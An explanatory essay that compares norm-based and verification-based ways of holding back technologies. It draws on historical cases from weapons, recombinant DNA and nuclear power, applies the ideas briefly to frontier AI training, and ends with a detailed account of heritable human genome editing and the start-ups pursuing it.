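# Norms and verification as ways to hold back a technology, and what suits frontier AI

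## Two ways to hold back a technology

Technological restraint means not developing or not using a feasible technology that someone wants. Biologists can edit the genes of a human embryo, for example, but almost none have tried to bring an edited embryo to term. Most governments that once considered building nuclear weapons do not have any. Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn new attention to the subject. Some researchers think the most capable AI systems may become too dangerous to build, at least for a while. Whether anyone could then stop companies and states from building them is partly a question of how people have held back other technologies that offered money or power.

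Many technologies are missing from the world for reasons other than restraint. Some are things nobody wants, such as a machine that spreads caviar on roads, an example from Grace (2022) in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Others are things engineers have tried and failed to build. Still others come late. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas notes that the flying shuttle reached weavers in 1733, after some five thousand years of weaving, seemingly because no one had spotted the opportunity. A delay counts as restraint only if it is deliberate, and only for as long as it lasts.

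### Disapproval, denial and inspection

People hold technologies back in two main ways, through norms and through verification. A norm is a shared expectation about what people may do, kept in force by conscience and the disapproval of others. Under norm-based restraint, a scientist who could go ahead with a technology declines, because she thinks it wrong or because colleagues, funders and customers would shun her for it. Under verification-based restraint, her opinion of the technology hardly matters, because she either cannot get an input it needs or expects inspectors to catch her.

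*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement are complying. Verification usually goes together with control of a chokepoint, an input or step that only a few suppliers provide, because inspectors can watch five factories far more easily than five thousand.

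In *The Law of the Horse*, a paper about the internet, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1999) sorted the constraints on behaviour into law, norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it or make it. Communities enforce norms by punishing people after the act, though people who have absorbed a norm also hold back beforehand. Architecture constrains people at the moment of the act, as when a would-be bomb maker has no enriched uranium. Inspection is closer to law, because it leaves the act possible and raises the odds of punishment.

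Those odds need not be very high. UNIDIR explains that a government that breaks a treaty can never be sure that its breach will go unnoticed, or for how long, and each additional source of information adds to its uncertainty. The timing of detection matters more. If a violation would threaten other countries' security, they must learn of it early enough to respond, ideally while the violator is still preparing.

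Few real cases rely on norms or verification alone. Inspection depends on norms, because an inspector's report does little to deter a government that does not mind the disapproval of others or whatever punishment follows. UNIDIR treats this as a basic limit on deterrence. Norms in turn depend on information, because colleagues can shun only the people they know have broken them. The research group AI Impacts makes a similar point in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, where its best example of an actor secretly doing what most people consider unethical is the Soviet Union's research on biological weapons. People with a conscience will still follow a norm that nobody can check, but this may leave only people without one pursuing the technology.

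The mixture shows up in arms control too. Drawing on earlier legal and military scholarship, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists four conditions under which agreements to limit weapons more often succeed:

- there is a clear line between the weapons that an agreement forbids and those it permits
- the weapon seems more horrible than it is militarily useful
- states can find out whether others comply
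- the agreement needs only a few states in order to work

Horror at a technology supports norms against it, while being able to find out about violations makes verification possible. The other two conditions help both, since a blurred line between what is allowed and what is forbidden makes it hard to inspect for violations or blame anyone for them.

Law can serve either mechanism, so it does not count as a third. In Lessig's example, a government that wants less smoking can ban it, tax it, pay for advertisements that make it shameful, or order manufacturers to remove the nicotine. Similarly, a government that wants to hold back a technology can pass a statute that puts force behind a profession's ethics, as the United States did in 1974 when it created institutional review boards, the committees that approve or refuse research on human subjects. It can also restrict supply, for instance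 by requiring a licence to export a machine. Even a mistaken belief about the law can hold a technology back. Maas reports that investors in England avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had outlawed them.

### The survey of untaken paths and its critics

Maas has made the broadest attempt to find out how often people hold back a technology. His survey covers technologies that people delayed, declined to build, or built and then abandoned. In an online comment, he said it had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more investigation. Examples in *Paths Untaken* include "death dust" (radioactive material for scattering over an enemy), American weather control during the Vietnam War, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, nuclear-powered aircraft, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have begun or considered.

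Maas concludes that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than one would predict from self-interest, and better than people at the time often expected. He also thinks the survey undercounts cases of restraint, because a weapon that a committee turned down leaves much less of a historical record, if any, than one that was built and used.

One objection is that many of these projects ended for ordinary military or economic reasons, and the documents support this in at least two cases. The first is the nuclear-powered aircraft, whose cancellation Maas attributes to worries about risk as well as cost. The programme ran from 1946 to 1961 and cost about $1 billion, according to the *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* by the GAO, the American government's auditor. In March 1961, when President Kennedy asked Congress to end it, he said that a militarily useful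 aircraft was still a very remote prospect and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars. He gave no safety reason, and listed the proposal among other savings.

Death dust, a name for radiological weapons, looks much the same. The security scholars Samuel Meyer, Sarah Bidgood and William Potter studied the American and Soviet programmes and, in an interview with Kaplan in *Death Dust*, gave three main causes for the end of both. The material was hard to produce and maintain, chemical and nuclear weapons came to look more useful, and neither side worried much about the other's programme. The Americans had chosen the isotope tantalum-182 but had no dedicated production line for it, because plutonium for bombs took priority. The Soviet programme faded once its senior backers were gone. The two governments later tried and failed to agree on a treaty against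 radiological weapons, but by then there was little left for a treaty to restrain.

Maas anticipates some of this. He grants that in some cases the people in charge simply thought the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and he attributes only "a few" cases to genuine concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure. But he argues that hindsight makes dropped technologies look less viable than they were, because observers assume that a technology a state gave up could never have worked. That is a fair warning, so the test should be what the decision-makers believed at the time. For the aircraft and the dust, those beliefs support the objection. The survey is therefore good evidence that technologies are not inevitable, but much weaker evidence that norms or inspection can stop one that works and is worth having. The 160 cases also cannot give a success rate, because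 nobody has counted the technologies that went ahead.

A better test would use cases where people held back a technology despite commercial pressure, meaning the profit, investment and competition that reward breaking or loosening a restraint. AI Impacts has looked for technologies that people held back despite large rewards, and has investigated three from its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*: geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate), nuclear power in some countries, and trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It estimates that geoengineering would bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a thousandth of that in cost. But AI Impacts itself notes a serious weakness in all three cases, which is that it is unclear who could have captured the gains. A cooler planet, for example, would benefit everyone, but no one could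 charge everyone for it.

### Four questions for every case

All this suggests four questions to put to any technology that seems to have been a case of restraint.

1. Was it feasible at the time?
2. Who stood to gain from it, and how much?
3. What stopped them?
4. How long did the restraint hold?

Durability here means how long a restraint holds, and with how few violations, once breaking it is feasible and advantageous. The nuclear aircraft doesn't meet this definition. No one has flown one in the sixty-five years since Kennedy's message, but doing so has not been both feasible and advantageous in that time.

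Vaccine trials with deliberate infection are a stronger example. They were feasible, since researchers ran at least 60 of them worldwide between 1970 and 2018. During the covid pandemic they might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month, which AI Impacts estimates would have saved many thousands of lives and between billions and trillions of dollars. That range is wide enough that the estimate should be treated with caution. It is doubtful how much of the money would have reached a manufacturer such as Pfizer or Moderna, although drug companies spend billions a year on trials and would like to spend less.

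A medical norm with legal force behind it held back these trials. Review boards take the blame when a trial they approved goes wrong and get little credit when one goes well, so they lean towards refusal. AI Impacts guesses that a company that defied them would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps gone out of business, a far heavier penalty than a fine. The norm delayed the first covid trial of this kind until after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. But 60 earlier trials are on record, so the norm amounted to strong reluctance rather than a ban.

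How durable a restraint needs to be depends on the technology. AI Impacts observes that two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as worrying as one, so a restraint that stops most of them prevents most of the danger. But if a single AI system could endanger the whole world, a restraint that stopped most such systems would still fail.

### What a frontier training run is

For frontier AI the first two questions are easy to answer, since companies already train such models and compete to sell them. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at or near the highest capability of its time. The model starts as a large set of numbers, called weights, with roughly random values. Software feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the prediction slightly better. It repeats this over trillions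 of words. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. After this training, developers refine the model for particular kinds of task, a stage called post-training. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes a growing focus on that stage as a source of improvement.

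A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^26 of them. Developers therefore split the work among many specialised chips in large data centres, which draw a lot of power and give inspectors something to look for. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that outsiders can detect these facilities and measure their computing power, that suppliers can refuse to sell the chips, and that a handful of firms dominate key steps in making them. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict. A finished model is also hard to contain, because anyone who holds the weights can copy them, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Most proposals for physical control therefore target training. These controls become less effective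 as training methods improve. By the estimates that Barnett collects, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a fixed limit on training compute that keeps a dangerous model out of reach one year may fail to do so the next.

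## How stigma and professional norms restrain

A norm restrains the people who would have to do the work, and it can keep restraining them however cheap the work becomes, as long as enough of them follow it. A cap on training compute, by contrast, can lose its effect as better training methods let developers build equally capable systems with less compute.

### From disapproval to refusal

Suppose a biologist could carry out a forbidden experiment and would gain from it. If she has absorbed the norm against it, she will refuse without weighing the gain. Otherwise, she still has to consider her reputation. Call the gain G, the chance that others find out q, and the loss they would then inflict on her L. She does better to hold back whenever q × L is larger than G.

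The size of q depends on where the gain comes from. A scientist who wants credit has to publish, and a company that wants customers has to tell them what it sells, so q is close to 1 for both. A secret weapons laboratory doesn't need to publish or sell anything, which helps explain how the Soviet Union could sign the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and keep its biological weapons programme.

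Most projects also need other people. The biologist needs a grant, reagents, assistants, perhaps an ethics committee's approval, and eventually a journal. The people who provide these have consciences and reputations too, and may refuse her. If enough of them do, their disapproval stops her much as a shortage of materials would. But she needs only one willing funder and one willing journal, so refusals work best in fields with few funders and journals. He Jiankui, for example, found enough help to produce the first gene-edited babies, in China in 2018.

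The physicist Leo Szilard tried to organise this sort of refusal in 1939, when he saw that nuclear fission might lead to a new weapon. He urged his colleagues to stop publishing on it, but some would not give up the credit. Aidinoff and Kaiser recount in *We've Been Here Before* that he then proposed that journals accept papers on fission, to establish who had been first, but hold back the sensitive ones until it was safe to print them. This made it easier to comply, but the scheme was still voluntary and nobody could enforce it. The withholding was also noticeable abroad. In the Soviet Union, Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues saw that fission papers were disappearing from the *Physical Review*, decided that their suspicions about a weapon were right, and pressed their government harder to take it seriously.

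### How a norm spreads

Szilard was what the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink call a norm entrepreneur, someone who tries to persuade others that an accepted practice is wrong. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), they described how such campaigns succeed among states. Persuasion is slow until roughly a third of states have accepted the norm. Then others follow quickly, many more because they want other governments' approval than because they are convinced. Eventually people stop debating the norm and take it for granted. One of their examples is the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which about 60 states supported in May 1997 and more than 120 signed that December.

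Finnemore and Sikkink add that a norm may fail in its purpose if certain critical states don't adopt it. The United States, for example, never joined the landmine treaty. If only a handful of countries could build some technology, a norm against it could spread to 150 other governments without restraining any country able to build it.

### Taboos on weapons

The best-known claims for the power of norms are about weapons. Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald argued in 1996 that military calculation cannot fully explain why states have refrained from using chemical and nuclear weapons that might have changed the course of a war. They thought a taboo had developed against using either kind, so leaders came to see doing so as abhorrent.

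Fear of retaliation is the obvious rival explanation to stigma. Hitler decided against large-scale gas warfare mainly because he feared that the Allies would gas Germany in return, according to a 1949 study cited in *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026). The Korean War is a better case for the taboo. Eisenhower did not use atomic weapons, even though many in his administration believed they could halt the Chinese counteroffensive. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, puts this down largely to worry about how people at home and abroad would react.

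This is the biologist's second reason for holding back, her reputation, applied to a president. If Tannenwald is right, a lot depends on whether the public would object, which researchers can test. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a fictional news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria and asked whether they would rather destroy it with a nuclear or a conventional strike. The odds of success varied between groups. When both strikes had a 90% chance of working, about a fifth of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance was 45%, about half did. Those who opposed nuclear use seemed mainly afraid of setting a precedent that other states might follow against America or its allies. If people held a taboo in the strict sense, their preferences would not change this much with the odds.

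Sagan and Valentino later got an even starker result. Stanford News (2017) reported their finding that 60% of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to prevent an invasion that might kill 20,000 American soldiers. But such answers depend on what people have in mind. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated a key question from that study with variations. More than 80% of their respondents agreed that civilians should never be the object of attack, according to UMass Amherst, and those first asked to think about law and ethics were much less likely to approve the strike.

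Allison and colleagues found stronger resistance. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 American adults pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The strikes varied at random in the weapon, the number of deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount") and the chance of success (95% or 65%). When the nuclear strike had a 95% chance and the non-nuclear strike a 65% chance, 76% chose the non-nuclear strike. Expected deaths mattered most overall, but people also disliked nuclear, biological and chemical weapons even when deaths and odds were the same.

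These results conflict less than they seem to. The gap in effectiveness was smaller in the later experiment, and the alternatives included cyberattacks, which respondents liked best. China and Russia, unlike al-Qaeda, can also retaliate with nuclear weapons, so some of the 76% may have been afraid of retaliation rather than appalled by nuclear use. In other experiments in the United States and India, which Lawfare describes, between 37% and 54% supported nuclear use even by a foreign country, but the targets again had no nuclear weapons. The public seems to have a real aversion to nuclear use that a large enough military advantage can outweigh.

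Presidents may feel the stigma against using nuclear weapons more or less strongly than the public does. Either way, no country has used one in war since August 1945, which is a long time for any restraint to last. But the temptation to use them was military and arose in occasional crises, and no company lost sales each year because they went unused.

### When many groups could do it

Nuclear non-use also needs only about ten governments to hold back. Many other technologies are within reach of far more groups, and a norm against using them has to work on every group. If each of N groups has a probability p of breaking the norm in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N. Suppose there are 100 groups and p is 1%, so that a group would go a century on average before breaking the norm. The chance of a year without a violation is then 0.99^100,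 or about 37%. The table gives this chance for other numbers of groups.

| Able groups | p = 1%, one year | p = 1%, ten years | p = 0.1%, one year | p = 0.1%, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 61% | 99.5% | 95% |
| 20 | 82% | 13% | 98% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.004% | 90% | 37% |

If 100 groups could build a technology, cutting that number to 10 helps about as much as making each group a tenth as likely to break the norm against building it. This is one reason to combine norms with control of a scarce input, which limits how many groups can build the technology.

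Assuming that groups act independently can make the estimated chance of a clean year too low or too high. Groups that share a culture tend to be reliable or unreliable together. Suppose there is an even chance that the norm is solid everywhere (p = 0) or weak everywhere (p = 2%). The average is still 1%, but the chance of a clean year rises to about 57%. However, when the norm does fail, it is likely to fail in several places at once. Groups also differ from each other. If one of the hundred has a 50% chance of going ahead and the other 99 have about 0.5% each, the average is again 1%, but the chance of a clean year falls to about 30%. An observer would then learn very little from the typical group's behaviour, so it makes sense to look for the exception.

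Members of a group also watch what happens to the first person who breaks a norm. They become less likely to break it themselves if colleagues punish that person severely, and more likely to if the person prospers. The latter happened in geoengineering research. Climate scientists long treated the subject as off limits, until Paul Crutzen, one of the most influential among them, published a paper in 2006 on cooling the planet with aerosols. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold two years later.

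This can happen even when nobody is greedy or reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) derives the same formula for people who all want what is best for everyone. Each person's estimate of an initiative's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the initiative is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. One of the paper's examples is a group of twenty countries that could each cool the climate alone. With the same figures, the chance that at least one would do so is 97%. The most optimistic member determines whether the initiative goes ahead, and that member's error is likely to be larger in a larger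 group.

They recommend that people in this position be slower to act alone than their own judgement suggests, either by pooling their information first or by requiring a higher estimated benefit. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both follow a standard bell curve, the best rule for two people is to act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54. For four people the threshold is 1. A professional norm that a scientist should wait for her field's agreement, even when she is personally convinced, has a similar effect. But the field may be wrong, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse wherever any one member can block a good idea. Their model leaves out profit, which would give some people a reason to want a high estimate and so raise p further.

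### The pause on recombinant DNA

In 1974 molecular biologists managed to restrain some of their own research, which Szilard's physicists had failed to do. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues worried that it might, for example, give dangerous bacteria genes for resisting antibiotics. In a letter published in *Science*, *Nature* and another leading journal, they called for a halt to some of these experiments until the field had assessed the risks. The halt was voluntary, like the pledges that AI companies make today, but it won considerable support.

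In February 1975 Berg's group met other biologists at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They recommended extending the halt for a time and matching each type of experiment to a suitable level of containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, drew heavily on this scheme in the guidelines it issued in June 1976 for researchers it funded. So the pause lasted about two years at most and ended in a set of conditions for doing the work.

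Other people wanted a say in the conditions. Aidinoff and Kaiser describe how, on the evening the NIH guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on experiments planned at Harvard and MIT. A local board then met twice a week through the autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules. The city's February 1977 ordinance went beyond the guidelines by requiring a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections. Biotechnology companies still soon clustered in Cambridge, which became known as "Genetown".

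Companies were also forming elsewhere to sell what the technique could make, among them Genentech in 1976. NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from the end of the 1970s. It is hard to say how much commercial pressure contributed, because by then years of experiments had also passed without the accidents Berg had feared.

Asilomar is a weaker case of restraint than its reputation suggests. The experiments were feasible and plenty of people wanted to do them, but in 1974 they stood to gain mostly scientific credit, and a short delay that applied to everyone was a small sacrifice for each of them. By the time there was serious money in the technique, the rules governed how laboratories used it and no longer held it back. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* (Issues in Science and Technology), the same two historians conclude that researchers' voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever,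 been enough, especially once a technology leaves the laboratory.

### Norms with rules behind them

Summarising case studies by AI Impacts, Korzekwa concludes that norms are a particularly strong deterrent when combined with enforceable regulation. The rules define exactly what is forbidden, and the norm makes it shameful to break them. Infection trials for vaccines worked this way, with review boards enforcing the rules.

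Nuclear power is the larger example. Public fear led to strict safety rules, which Korzekwa estimates raised the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold. A chief executive who proposed ignoring them to save money would put his reputation at serious risk. The effect also reinforced itself. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of new plants by a constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology. After that, American utilities built fewer plants, learned less from building them, and saw costs rise. According to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, no construction of a new American plant began after 1978 until 2013.

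Nuclear power was plainly feasible, and replacing coal with it could have saved the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, at least some of which utilities might have kept. So this restraint held for decades against a commercial interest. But it was local and partial. France kept building reactors while Italy banned them, and existing plants still supplied about a fifth of American electricity. Like Maas's survey, the AI Impacts cases cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

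Adding a penalty can weaken a norm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When parents came late to collect their children, a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, and then six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, a little under three dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled, probably because parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now felt that they were paying for her time.

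This is compatible with what AI Impacts found, because the penalties were so different. The fine was small enough that parents could treat it as a fee, whereas utilities could not pay to skip a safety standard and drug companies could not pay to skip a review board. An enforceable rule probably strengthens a norm when it blocks the act outright or adds to the disgrace, and weakens it when it looks like a price. The effect of a small fine is also hard to reverse. When the Haifa centres dropped theirs, parents kept coming late as often as they had under the fine.

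## Heritable genome editing under commercial pressure

Heritable genome editing has had investors since 2025, despite a professional norm against it and laws that support the norm. It means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or early embryo and then using it to start a pregnancy. The change can reach every cell of the resulting child, including eggs or sperm, so the child's descendants may inherit it.

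Gene therapy for a patient alters only somatic cells, which play no part in reproduction. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* gives the example of a boy born in 2024 with a rare metabolic disorder. Doctors in Philadelphia corrected a single letter of DNA in his liver cells. A mistake would have harmed the boy, but he would probably not have passed it on.

### Faults that remain

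The standard editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, uses a short guide molecule to find a matching stretch of DNA and a protein to cut both strands there. The cell repairs the cut, and researchers try to steer the repair towards the sequence they want. Early embryos are bad at this kind of repair, and earlier studies found chromosome errors in up to half the cells in edited embryos.

A newer tool, the base editor, nicks only one strand of DNA and chemically changes a single letter. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested it at Columbia University on two sites, one in a cholesterol gene and one in the genes for fetal haemoglobin. The two targeted chromosomes were intact in all 117 cells they examined from edited embryos. When they injected the editor as a finished protein, about a third of the embryos continued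 to develop normally.

Two faults remained. The first was off-target editing, a change at a place that resembles the target. How often this happened depended heavily on the guide. With the cholesterol guide, the team found a single unintended site in embryos, edited less than 1% of the time. The haemoglobin guide led to edits at 11 of the 14 suspect sites they checked. At the worst site, about 37% of the DNA they read had changed, only modestly less than at the intended target. Choosing guides carefully may avoid most off-target edits.

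The other fault, mosaicism, is harder to fix. A mosaic embryo has cells with different versions of the edited gene, and seven of the nine embryos that the team checked for mosaicism were mosaic. This happened partly because the team injected each fertilised egg after it had copied its chromosomes, when it had four copies of the gene to edit instead of two. The editor could change some copies and miss others, and the egg then passed them unevenly to its cells as it divided.

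Mosaicism also makes safety tests on embryos unreliable. A clinic can remove a few cells from an embryo and test them, but they usually come from the outer layer, while the fetus grows from the inner cells. Testing every cell would destroy the embryo, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). Jerabek and colleagues think that editing sooner, before the egg copies its chromosomes, could avoid mosaicism, but they did not have enough data to tell, and they call clinical use premature. *Nature* published their study in September 2026. In IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), Jerabek says the aim was to understand how embryos repair DNA, not to develop a way of modifying people.

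### A small medical need and a larger market

Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease already have an alternative to editing. If each parent carries one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a 75% chance of being free of the disease, so a clinic can create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), test them and transfer a healthy one. Selection fails only when every embryo would have the disease, for example when both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene.

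Such couples are rare. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that editing could help in this way with fewer than a dozen American births a year. A 2020 report by American and British science academies estimated that India might have up to 200 such couples affected by the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and sub-Saharan Africa perhaps thousands affected by sickle cell disease.

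The start-ups have suggested that editing might eventually cost about $5,000 per embryo. If a dozen American couples with the strongest medical case each had ten embryos edited every year, the market would be worth $600,000 a year, too little to repay a serious investment. But IVF led to about 96,000 American births in 2023. If parents had paid for ten edited embryos for each of a tenth of those births, the revenue would have been $480 million. So nearly all the commercial pressure comes from uses beyond the strongest medical case.

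Some of those uses are still medical. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises the start-up Preventive, thinks that if editing proved safe, it might help an older woman who produces only a few embryos and needs every one. But at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of another company, argued that there was little benefit in curing disease this way, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Intelligence depends on a great many genes as well as upbringing, and nobody knows which combination to edit. People may want to buy such edits before anyone knows how to make them. Nucleus Genomics, an American company, already charges $9,999 to screen embryos for diseases and for traits such as eye colour and IQ.

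### Statements, licences and laws

Scientific bodies have repeatedly said that heritable genome editing should stop short of pregnancy. The organisers of the 2023 international summit on genome editing said that heritable editing had not been shown to be safe and effective, and that the public debate was unfinished. In May 2025 two scientific societies that work on gene and cell therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year moratorium. They renewed the call in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, which asks regulators, funders, journal editors and societies to deny legitimacy to anyone who pursues heritable editing outside established legal and ethical frameworks.

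Some companies in this field have a commercial interest in restraint, which helps explain the industry's support. Its members sell treatments for patients, and the statement warns that a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in all genetic medicine. A cheap embryo edit might also one day compete with therapies that can cost $2 million or more.

The line is at pregnancy, so research on embryos in the laboratory can continue. In June 2026, the University of Cambridge's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* announced another base-editing experiment, on how a gene works in early development. The line is clear enough that everyone can tell when someone has crossed it. But the permitted research also makes it easier to cross, since anyone who wants to make a baby from an edited embryo can use the findings.

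A US provision forbids federal spending even on research with human embryos, and this refusal by the largest funder has left an opening for a company that wants a product. The Columbia team relied instead on the technology-transfer office of a Prague institute and later on the institute's foundation. Nucleus is now paying for more research there and hopes eventually to offer editing to its customers.

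Patents are a less visible barrier. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses the base editor and a related tool, and told Undark that its written licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline. Nonprofits do not need such a licence for internal research, but a company that wants to sell edited embryos does, at least where the patents apply, so the institute can enforce its ethical policy by contract.

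In *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibit using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and none that expressly permits it. In November 2026, Wits University reported that still no country had a law explicitly permitting it. Some laws are unclear. South African lawyers, for example, disagree over whether a section of their health act written to prohibit reproductive cloning also covers editing.

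For about a decade, the United States Congress has blocked trials of heritable genome editing through a rider of roughly a hundred words in its annual spending bills, rather than a permanent ban. Such a trial would need the agreement of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the rider stops the agency from considering the application. The agency must treat the application as never received, so the trial cannot lawfully begin. Because the rider needs renewal with each spending bill, its opponents only have to persuade Congress to leave it out, rather than repeal a statute.

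### He Jiankui and the norm in 2018

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, ignored the norm years before the start-ups appeared. He edited embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV, and used three of the embryos to start pregnancies (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*). Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child the following year. Nobody has shown that the edit protects them from HIV.

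He Jiankui told some scientists abroad about his plans, including researchers at Stanford, and emailed the Nobel laureate Craig Mello about the first pregnancy months before the twins' birth. Mello and others expressed disapproval or concern, and some urged him to follow proper procedures, but none of them raised a public alarm. Stanford later found that its researchers had done nothing wrong. There was also no obvious authority for a worried foreign colleague to call. Because the disapproval stayed private, it had almost no consequences for He when it could still have stopped him.

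He Jiankui wanted scientific credit for the births, so the prospect of exposure did not deter him either. A norm can deter only someone who believes that others will enforce it, and he seems to have misjudged the penalty, expecting acclaim or at least a divided reaction.

The norm was enforced only after the births. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui at once, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. China had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo until it added one to its criminal code in 2021. The punishment and the new law came too late for the three children, who will live with any effects of the editing, but they may have deterred others. No one else has announced such a birth in the eight years since. An article by a Boston journalist, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society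 (a Californian group critical of heritable editing), describes scientists who privately favour a more liberal approach but won't say so publicly, no doubt with He's fate in mind.

The stigma has attached to He much more than to people connected with him. According to Cross (2026), in *Q&A*, the biotech entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced an apparent marriage to He and then its end. Even so, when she co-founded Manhattan Genomics in 2025, a prominent fertility doctor and two reproductive biologists from a major primate centre agreed to contribute.

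### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Tie told NPR (2025) that her company wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". The company was the first to announce that it would try to create gene-edited babies, but others soon drew attention too. 凤凰网's *OpenAI奥尔特曼参投，“设计婴儿”是一门怎样的生意？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report, states that by October 2026 Preventive had raised nearly $30 million from investors including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Two competitors had closed by then without announcing a scientific breakthrough.

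| Company | What it set out to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Find out whether editing can safely prevent serious disease | Funded; says it will establish safety before selling anything |
| Bootstrap Bio | Edit embryos, with intelligence a large part of its pitch | Closed in late 2025 after failing to raise more money |
| Manhattan Genomics | Prevent genetic disease by correcting embryos | Closed after a dispute between its founders; returned its capital |
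| Origin Genomics | Correct mutations that cause severe inherited disease | Launched by Tie in March 2026; testing its technique in cells |
| Nucleus Genomics | Sell embryo screening, and editing later | Screening on offer at more than 165 clinics; funding research at Columbia |

Bootstrap's founder, Chase Denecke, said the company had raised some money but couldn't raise more. He found that few venture capitalists understood the technology or how it would make money. At Manhattan Genomics, Tie and her co-founder Eriona Hysolli fell out over where the company should operate. The choice of country largely determines whether the final product is legal, whereas founders in most industries could choose based on cost.

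Several companies have looked abroad for this reason. Denecke expected his first customers to be parents who travelled to countries with loose IVF rules, and Bootstrap considered running gene-editing trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Preventive was reportedly considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Tie's new company, Origin Genomics, instead promised at its launch to work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the company was still testing its technology for repairing genes in cells.

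American law on embryo editing might loosen. In 2025 some observers told NPR that the Trump administration's dislike of regulation and support for IVF could lead to a change. While Manhattan Genomics existed, it campaigned to revise the rider, and people at the Berkeley meeting talked about removing it. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo was still illegal in the United States when Undark described the companies in 2026, after Origin's launch.

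### The case for going ahead

The founders have a better case than the talk of smarter babies suggests. Treating a patient means getting a gene editor into the right organs, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous. In 2022 a 27-year-old man with muscular dystrophy died of an immune reaction to the virus that carried his treatment. Lucas Harrington, Preventive's co-founder, argues that editing the genome of someone who is already ill usually can't undo the damage. An edit in a one-cell embryo could in principle reach every organ, for thousands of dollars instead of millions, and spare later generations the disease. In *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026), Harrington says embryo editing could be "one of the most important health technologies of the century" if it proves safe.

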